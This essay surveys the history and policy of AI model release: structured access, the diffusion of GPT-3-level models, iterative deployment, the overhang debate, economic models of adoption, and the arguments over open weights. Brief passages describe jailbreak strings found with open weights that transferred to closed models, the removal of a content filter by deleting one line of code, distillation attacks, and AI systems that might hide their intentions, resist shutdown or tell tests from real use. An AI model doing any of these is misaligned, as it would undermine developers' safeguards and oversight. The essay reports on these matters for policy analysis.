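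OpenAI considered some uses of its GPT-3 interface generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. Other firms could build products on GPT-3 with OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI preferred products with a narrow purpose. It didn't want open-ended chatbots, but it would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions.

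A firm could build the mathematics chatbot without retraining GPT-3. Its software would add each user's question to the end of a prepared text containing several mathematics questions with answers and a question about politics with a polite refusal. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern. Because every prompt passed through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could notice if the firm later dropped the restriction. OpenAI could also limit how many requests each of its customers sent, making it harder to train a copy of the model on its answers.

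Researchers have also tried to protect downloadable models by encrypting the weights or adding extra ones that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, but Shevlane called this approach an uphill struggle. Keeping a model on a server has drawbacks too, because small laboratories may not be able to afford the hosting and outside scientists can't look inside the model. To address the second problem, he suggested that scientists could send the developer an analysis program to run and get back the results.

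Shevlane answered the objection that structured access puts a few companies in charge by arguing that open release distributes power less widely than people assume. Downloading a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it. Spreading a technology can also strengthen those who are already powerful. If handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit because they have the legal right to use them. Likewise, AI surveillance helps employers more than employees, who have no authority to monitor their bosses.

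These are good reasons to doubt that openness makes people equal, but they don't make the developer more accountable. Shevlane relied on governments or independent bodies to do that by setting the rules for access. The Stanford report similarly suggested that a neutral board choose who gets a model early in a staged release. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. In 2020, OpenAI itself made these decisions for GPT-3.

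### How GPT-3-level models spread

Controlling access to one model doesn't stop other developers from building an equivalent. The most detailed study of how quickly they matched GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier in 2022. It examines nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of them were similar to GPT-3 in design and roughly as capable or more so. The other two were clearly weaker, and one of these came from EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that was trying to replicate GPT-3.

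Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it until a year later. The first successful replica of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper and scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta let approved researchers download the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. As late as November 2022, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

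| Cottier's best estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough, and those for GPT-3's total computing cost range from $15 million to $130 million. Much of the fall in cost came from better chips.

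Computing power was the main obstacle to building such a model, costing a typical project about 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise was the next obstacle, since a team needed at least two years of combined experience with very large models. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a well-funded AI company, alone or with partners. Using a finished model was far cheaper. With downloaded weights, one good computer science graduate could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing, so releasing the weights made the capability available to many people who could never have built the model themselves.

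Cottier judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do had sped up the spread most, more than donated computing power or free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but until they saw OpenAI's results they didn't know that making language models much larger would improve them so reliably. Cottier's best guess was that without the published papers, it would have taken about six more months for anyone else to find this out, with a range of one to 18 months.

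Excitement about GPT-3 grew most when people with access to the interface began posting its output on Twitter. The interface kept the weights secure but let rivals see that the model was worth copying. Some researchers concerned about AI risk argued that the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed how much models improved with scale.

For developers with fewer resources, practical help mattered more. A cloud-computing company gave EleutherAI free computing power, and French research agencies paid for the training of BLOOM, a model anyone could download. NVIDIA had published the code it used to train its large version of GPT-2. Shevlane made GPT-2's release the case study of his doctoral thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*. Gokaslan told him that with NVIDIA's code and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's decision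 not to publish GPT-3's training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but Meta by only two weeks.

Waiting to publish also slowed the spread of capabilities. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the wait was nerve-racking because it would be damaging if a competitor published first.

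Cottier recommended restricting access to computing power above all, and urged leading developers to be more careful about sharing key insights. He warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one area of AI, and that many of his broader conclusions rested on argument and intuition. He also assumed that slower diffusion would be better overall, mainly because it could delay transformative AI and leave fewer developers racing to build it. Slowing diffusion in this way would also leave the strongest models with the few companies that could already afford to make them.

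## The case for frequent small releases, 2022–2024

OpenAI at first gave only approved users access to GPT-3, but in late November 2022 it opened a chatbot, ChatGPT, to anyone who signed up. Three months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) why the company thought frequent releases were safer. Under this policy, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and uses what happens with one to prepare for the next. This differs from the staged release of GPT-2, which spread a single model over nine months.

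### Learning while little is at stake

Altman was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a company that planned in isolation would probably prepare for the wrong problems. In his view, releasing weaker systems would reveal mistakes while they did little harm, and would let people and governments try the technology and write rules for it before it became very powerful. He wanted to avoid a powerful system arriving with no weaker ones to learn from, which would leave humanity "one shot to get it right".

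The policy concerns how fast capabilities are released and doesn't settle who holds them. Altman hoped that wide access would decentralise power, but he also wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything. ChatGPT ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so the release was gradual but control stayed concentrated. Altman said the company would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, but he gave no threshold for making that change.

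The case for frequent small releases assumes that AI progress is continuous, an assumption OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* makes explicit. It argues that if AI becomes powerful in one jump, the only way to practise is to treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history, saying that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The record supports him, since OpenAI took measurements between the four releases and used them to justify continuing.

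### ChatGPT as the test case

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, a record at the time, as the economist Joshua Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The chatbot was sudden for nearly everyone except businesses, which had been building on GPT-3 for two years and saw it as an incremental step.

Some of what followed fits Altman's argument well. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot threatened some users. Nobody came to harm, and millions of people learned that companies couldn't fully control their products. The next month, computer scientists and AI developers signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. The pause didn't happen, but by the end of 2024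 Britain and the United States had government institutes for testing models, and 16 companies had signed safety commitments at an international summit. Although ChatGPT's release was only one cause of this, it is hard to imagine governments moving so fast over a technology that few voters had tried.

Rivals also learned from ChatGPT's release. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single index of general capability, on which a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scores 113. By July 2023 Google, Meta and Anthropic had released models scoring 115, 114 and 120. The margins of error for all four scores overlap, so the models may have been about equally capable. Google's sister company DeepMind had been able to build such models since 2020, so what rivals learned was probably that the public wanted a chatbot and that companies slow to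 offer one would lose customers.

The most common objection to iterative deployment is that releases intensify races between developers. One commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of Altman's essay, wrote that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer and made it harder for developers to coordinate. In the race model described earlier, the leading developer also has less room for precautions when its lead is smaller.

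Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) reconstructs an argument its author had often heard, that a careful developer should go fast now and slow down later. Suppose the developer is two years ahead and can use up that lead only once, by slowing down. Slowing down now would give safety researchers two more years to study chatbots that say rude things, while waiting until dangerous systems are close would give them two more years to study those systems, which is worth far more.

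The reply depends on the lead lasting, and the blog points out that OpenAI's leads had not lasted. Several companies had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and start-ups soon matched its image generator. The reply also requires the developer to slow down when its products are most valuable. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but the charter did not specify who would judge how close, or how safety-conscious, the other project was.

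### Would waiting make the next jump larger?

Altman wrote in a footnote to his essay that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is a stock of chips or ideas that developers could use at once to make AI much stronger if they chose to or were allowed to.

A commenter on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined that the world stops training stronger models for three years, while three generations of chips appear, each four times as good as the one before. When training resumes, the same billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing power. Capabilities might then jump to where they would have been without the pause, giving nobody time to get used to the stages in between. Undiscovered improvements to algorithms could accumulate too. If researchers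 leave easy ones unfound, an advanced AI might find them by itself and improve quickly without a conspicuous new data centre.

The argument needs all of these premises:

- Chips keep getting better at much the same pace during the pause.
- Developers can put the extra computing power to good use immediately.
- The restriction ends suddenly, or developers evade it.
- Delayed but rapid progress is more dangerous than the same progress spread out evenly.

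AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) casts doubt on the second premise. A very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size, and a company that stops improving its models loses revenue, investment and staff. The paper estimates that progress after a pause would most likely fall between resuming at the old rate and catching up completely. The third premise depends on politics, since a limit that rises a little each year would never release a large backlog at once.

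There is little historical evidence of sudden catch-up after technological progress is interrupted. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for trends that caught up after outside events interrupted them. He found one partial case, the land speed record. The Second World War halted progress on the record in 1939, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but progress didn't quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. Heninger suggests that bans rarely end completely, that investors and talented people leave a field under a ban, and that a pause in AI would slow chip development because AI companies buy so many chips.

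Readers offered counterexamples. In the discussion under the forum version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader cited the treaty that limited battleships between the world wars, after which the US Navy grew enormously. Heninger replied that the tonnage figures were unreliable and that the size of a navy mostly reflects the threat of war. Another reader made the fair objection that research into the technology itself limits progress in most technologies, whereas the limit for AI may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the relevant cases are the few in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving.

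Even if all its premises are true, the overhang argument supports frequent training rather than frequent release. A developer that trains a new model every few months and releases none of them leaves no chips idle, but the gap between what its staff know and what everyone else knows grows. AI Impacts observes that safety researchers could get much of the benefit of new models through private access, while preparing society seems to require wide use. The case for frequent release therefore depends on the need to prepare society.

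OpenAI's conduct has also weakened the argument. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which someone worried about an overhang would avoid, though this bears more on his sincerity than on the argument's logic. The site's more substantial objection is that steady growth in computing power could still produce a sudden change in AI capabilities if intelligence has thresholds, as the change from chimpanzees to humans suggests. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* called for the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and resilience can keep up.

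### What harmless failures can teach

A developer that releases a model to learn from it should presumably wait for the lessons before releasing the next. Astral Codex Ten described real gradualism as releasing a model, waiting until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can, and then releasing another. Instead, ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months. Safety researchers told the blog that existing models already kept them fully occupied.

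Lessons from early releases may also fail to carry over to more capable systems. A developer whose chatbot insults someone can see the failure and fix it, but might get no second chance with an AI that could hide its intentions or prevent people from switching it off. OpenAI responds that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, though it concedes that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Experience probably carries over better for misuse than for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to, because developers can watch how fraudsters and hackers adapt their methods to each new model. Small public releases can also hide large advances inside a company, which a later section discusses.

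Small steps also make caution over any single release less valuable. The forum post *Staged release* argues that giving a few users access first has little benefit when a new model is barely better than those already available, and almost none if the developer has tested it well and monitors its use. The post makes exceptions for models near the point where a modest advance could allow catastrophic misuse, and for developers with poor tests or safeguards. It also says that no company was yet doing everything else very well. In such cases, it suggests withholding fine-tuning and the software that turns a model into an agent until a limited release has revealed the problems. A commenter added that staging matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

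In December 2024 Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* applied the idea of early release to safety rules instead of models. Mature industries such as nuclear power can calculate their risks because they know which accidents they are guarding against. AI developers can't yet do this, and Karnofsky thought that reaching the same standard could take decades. He recommended "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add certain protections if its model shows a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind called its version "exploratory", and OpenAI labelled its own a beta. Karnofsky wanted critics to ask how often companies revised these documents and whether they resolved the open questions, rather than complain that early versions lacked rigour.

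Karnofsky admitted that governments can't revise laws as easily as companies can revise their commitments, because each change means another political fight. He suggested laws that require companies to publish a plan but leave the details to them. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Regardless of those interests, a weakness of his proposal is that a company can weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it, so counting revisions doesn't show whether the public is any safer.

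### When it pays to wait

Two economic models show more precisely what the disagreement depends on. Both concern how fast society adopts a technology rather than how a developer releases it, but a release makes wide adoption possible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. For each sector:

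- *O* and *N* are its current output with the old and the new technology;
- *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the two technologies;
- *d* is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*;
- *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming at all;
- *λ* is the yearly rate at which it strikes, if it is coming;
- *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back afterwards;
- *ρ* is the yearly rate at which society discounts the future.

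In the simplest case, where damage is at least as large as output, a sector should switch only when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the yearly risk of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back, multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and *N* grows relative to *O*, so sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where damage would be smallest.

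In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't return to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the formula, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

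If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because permanent damage grows along with the technology. Dividing by *ρ* − *G* multiplies a yearly loss by about 71 when growth is slower and by 500 when it is 3.8%. Much of this effect comes from how close 3.8% is to the 4% discount rate, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In sectors where damage would be smaller than output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

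Private firms would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company may profit from AI-written disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that vary by sector or, failing that, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks lower.

Their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harms only through use. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability that it is harmful is *μ*, and a benefit in the second period counts *δ* times as much as one in the first. Adoption in the first period, *x*, runs from 0 (no use) to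 1 (full use). If the technology is harmful, *x* is also the probability of finding out before the second period.

If *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *μ* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.9, full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so someone who could never learn anything would refuse the technology. If society can drop the technology once it proves harmful, there is a 60% chance that it is harmless and yields 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today. The total is then +0.34, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether the technology is harmful. If society can't drop it, the second period also has an expected value of −0.2, worth −0.18 today, and the total is −0.38.

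Testing before release changes the conclusion again. If tests would detect a harmful technology 80% of the time, waiting one period and adopting the technology only if the tests find no harm is worth about 0.40.

| Choice in the first period | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | +0.34 | −0.38 |
| No use and no tests | 0 | 0 |
| No use, with tests that catch 80% of harmful technologies | +0.40 | +0.40 |

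In the reversible case, full use is better than waiting unless the tests catch more than about 72%. A partial trial can make sense even when adoption is irreversible. With *μ* at 0.34 instead of 0.4 and no tests, full use would still lose a little, but using the technology at about half scale in the first period has an expected value of about +0.12.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products such as drugs, whose effects don't depend much on how people behave in response. Such tests are likely to miss harms that appear only after millions of people change their habits, as when students stop writing their own essays. This favours iterative deployment for finding social effects, but testing before release for dangers such as help with weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

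A developer can withdraw a model offered through an interface, unlike one with open weights, but withdrawing it doesn't reverse every effect of its release. If OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down in January 2023, its rivals would still have known what they had learned from it. Neither economic model includes rivals, so both leave out the harm that critics of ChatGPT's release cared about most.

### How smoothly the public frontier has moved

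The case for iterative deployment also depends on each step being small. Epoch AI's index, with data up to 1 September 2026, offers a rough check. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than a month after Altman's essay. It scores 126, about 13 points above GPT-3.5. The best released models then improved by only about 6 points a year, not counting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 equals about two years of progress. No released model scored higher than GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, which scored only 0.3 points more.

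OpenAI's first reasoning models brought another burst of progress. In September 2024 o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record, and o1 added 6.0 more that December. Each of the next 11 records, up to June 2026, beat the one before it by 3.2 points or less. The frontier has moved quite smoothly since the end of 2024, but at 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Society has therefore had less time to adjust to each point.

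Many of the scores are uncertain by several points, as much as most of these steps. The index also averages many skills, so a leap in one of them, such as breaking into computer networks, might barely change it. And it includes only released models, so the line could look smooth even if an unreleased model had made a large jump.

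## Open weights and how capabilities spread, 2023–2024

OpenAI could change or withdraw ChatGPT because the model never left its servers. Meta tried something between this and open release with LLaMA, a language model it announced in February 2023. Researchers could ask for the weights, and Meta decided who received them. On 3 March, a week after the first requests came in, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that this was the first time a big technology company's private AI model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak.

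In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download free and for most companies to use commercially. Training it took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calculates was worth about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Meta's best model was by then roughly as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT, but still well behind GPT-4, the most capable public model, whose weights stayed private. Even so, nobody could assume any longer that a few companies' interfaces would be the only way to use a model close to the frontier.

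### Six channels

Open release is one way a capability spreads. The slowest way is independent replication, in which another developer trains an equivalent model from scratch. Rethink Priorities found that Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 this way. The first developer can't stop a rival with enough money and engineers from doing this, but it can avoid publicizing that the capability is possible.

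Published methods make replication easier. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that leading developers had become reluctant to publish and that their techniques now spread mainly when employees changed companies. Developers have less control over this route than over publication.

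Computing costs also fall regardless of what any one developer does. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can do the same through a public interface, without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long-running dispute over what separates fraud from standard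 industry practice. A developer can make distillation harder by closing accounts and limiting requests, but it can't fully prevent it while selling access to the model.

Leaks and theft give the recipient the model itself. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues expected frequent leaks because model weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Good security helps, but a developer that sends copies to outsiders, as Meta did with LLaMA, also depends on their honesty and security.

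The last channel, deliberate open release, is entirely the developer's choice and spreads capabilities immediately. When one company publishes a model, competitors lose the advantage they had kept through secrecy at that level of capability. A cautious developer can close or narrow most of the channels for its own models, but it cannot control cheaper computing or what a less cautious rival publishes.

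### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how falling costs affect the distribution of capabilities. It distinguishes performance, a direct measurement such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as writing working software. Performance tends to rise smoothly with computing power, while a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some threshold.

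A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *b*, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

*b* = *H*(*i*) and *p* = *A*(*b*), so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

*H* stands for the price performance of hardware and *A* for the efficiency of algorithms. Improvements in both have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance each year, so the actors with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before.

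The paper draws these curves without numbers, but it reports two rates that are enough to work out an example. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates cut the cost of training to a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that pace, training that cost $1,000 in 2017 would have cost about $6 in 2021, close to the actual $5.

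Suppose a model that can break into hospital networks without human help would cost $350 million to train today. A leading developer spends $100 million on each model, a smaller company $10 million and a university group $50,000. As in the paper's basic case, the budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and each actor can use only the models it trains.

| Years from now | Cost of training the hacking model | What $100 million buys, at today's costs | Who can afford the hacking model |
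|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350 million | $100 million | Nobody |
| 1 | $98 million | $356 million | The leader |
| 3 | $7.7 million | $4.5 billion | The leader and the company |
| 7 | $48,000 | $730 billion | All three |

The falling costs in the second column show the access effect, and the rising amounts in the third show the performance effect. The delay between any two actors depends only on the ratio of their budgets and the rate of improvement. The leader has ten times the company's budget, so it is always ln(10)/ln(3.56), or about 1.8 years, ahead. If a more dangerous capability costs ten times as much as the hacking model, the leader will reach it just as the company reaches the hacking model, so the leader usually meets each new danger first.

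In reality, the largest developers have raised their budgets much faster than others. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every two years, it would have the hacking model after about nine months instead of twelve, while the other two would wait as long as before. The largest developers also keep some of their best techniques and custom chips to themselves, which widens the gap further.

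The lead can also shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling, because followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, extra computing power gave the richest developers almost no advantage. But in a direct contest, such as high-speed trading, a tiny advantage in performance can still win most of the profits. A hacker trying to get past a defender's AI may be in a similar contest.

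The biggest spender does not always encounter a danger first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and tools like it could help someone design a biological weapon. A leading developer may also fail to notice a dangerous capability in its own system until after release. The example's dates are rough because its rate of algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, and progress in algorithms tends to come in separate breakthroughs.

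Pilz and colleagues wanted governments to prepare during the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its wider spread. A leader could use its stronger model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. This might not work in biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. In the paper's final version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) add that a developer might recognise a model as uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, but others would still become able to build one as costs fell.

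Open release removes most of this preparation time. If the leader published the hacking model's weights after a year, the university group would have it six years sooner, because running a finished model costs far less than training one.

### Should developers publish the weights?

Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They were concerned about extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. They accepted that the models of 2023 were probably not yet that dangerous. But Anthropic had reported that its models might substantially help people misuse biology within two to three years, and Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous.

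Like Shevlane and Dafoe, they thought openness helps defenders less with AI than with ordinary software. Flaws in an AI model are harder to find and often have no simple fix, and criminals have a strong incentive to keep using the flawed version after the developer has fixed it.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Deleting a single line of code disabled the content filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Teaching a model new dangerous skills is harder, because it takes suitable data and some expertise, but anyone with the weights can do it unobserved. Developers therefore can't determine from tests before release what the model will be able to do afterwards.

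Publishing one model's weights can even weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private. Open weights also helped safety research in this case, since the researchers needed them to find the weakness.

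Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and more public involvement in decisions. They also wanted governments to be able to enforce safety measures through licences, liability and fines.

Kapoor and colleagues were less willing to give up open weights. They pointed out that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may behave, while people with the weights can adapt a model to their own values, study it without needing permission and use it without sending private data to anyone. They expected open weights to increase competition among firms that build products on AI, but not among the few companies that supply the chips. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though others were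 at universities.

On risk, they asked what open models add to the dangers that already exist. A language model that describes a dangerous virus increases the risk very little if the same description is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for assessing this marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
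3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add, compared with existing technology or with closed models.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One of the six, the paper by Seger and colleagues, discussed cyberattacks without covering the existing risk, any evidence of added risk, or the uncertainties. A study of whether open models could help people obtain pandemic viruses omitted four steps. Because of these gaps, the studies didn't show on their own that open models had made the world more dangerous, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the gaps don't make the studies wrong.

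Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws. Hackers already had free automated tools, there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators let unskilled people make such images of a particular person, and many of the generators ran on a phone or laptop. Since copies of the generators were already widespread, they recommended acting against specially adapted models and the websites that spread the images.

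A developer can't use the six steps alone to decide whether to release a model, because they include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. They also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The results also depend heavily on the comparison in the fourth step, because comparing each open model only with the previous one would miss a gradual rise in total risk.

The two papers disagree more about who should bear the burden of proof than about the facts. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to show that a highly capable model is safe enough before they publish it. Kapoor and colleagues wanted solid evidence of added risk before governments impose rules that open developers may be unable to follow, such as a requirement to monitor how strangers use a downloaded model. That standard is reasonable for a technology that governments can recall, but it is much harder to defend for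 a first release of weights with a catastrophic capability, because the evidence might come only after the harm.

### The US government decides to watch

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report concluded that the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models.

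NTIA adopted a strict version of marginal risk with three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines. For any policy that restricted weights, the risk also had to exceed that from weights already public, because no rule could recall them. Mistral, a French company, had for example distributed one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

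NTIA said that no existing model, open or closed, gave non-experts more help with weapons than the internet did. It also thought that AI might simply continue a long trend of hacking tools becoming easier to get.

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. Possible actions ranged from letting the public use a model only through its developer's servers to banning its distribution completely. Closed models would give the most useful warning, because open models were likely to match them within months or years. NTIA called this open-weight lag the "policymaking runway". Regulators can prevent a capability from spreading only if they act during that time.

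NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks, and that most research examined models that were already public, so proof of danger might come too late. Simple thresholds would also go out of date. Biden's order covered models with tens of billions of parameters, but within months Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was beating the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and by that July the United States had no binding rules for open-weight models.

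### The same arguments with stronger models

Progress since 2024 has made the dangers that Seger and colleagues described more concrete. They had to argue from systems that nobody had built, but in 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone. Progress has not affected their point about irreversibility, which never depended on how capable models were.

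Mythos undermines Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring verdict on security flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also assumed that stronger models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which now looks doubtful. Anthropic tried to preserve defenders' better access by giving the model to selected ones first, but an open-weight model of equal ability would end that advantage. The six steps are as useful as before, but anyone who applied them to a model like Mythos would have to reconsider the answers to the second, fourth and fifth.

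The evidence on biology is less direct. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The timing fits the two to three years Anthropic had forecast in 2023, but the company was judging its own prediction and, as Özcan and colleagues point out, didn't disclose its tests and thresholds. After that warning, NTIA's statement that no model was more help than the internet is no longer safe to rely on. Within about two months, an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, but those don't measure help with weapons. Two American reviews, by RAND and the National Academies of Sciences, agreed that making a biological weapon still took substantial expertise, even with the AI of the time.

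According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, a comparison needed to measure marginal risk. Advanced models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. This is a problem for both Seger and colleagues, who wanted to use such tests to decide what developers may publish, and NTIA, which wanted to use them to warn the government in time.

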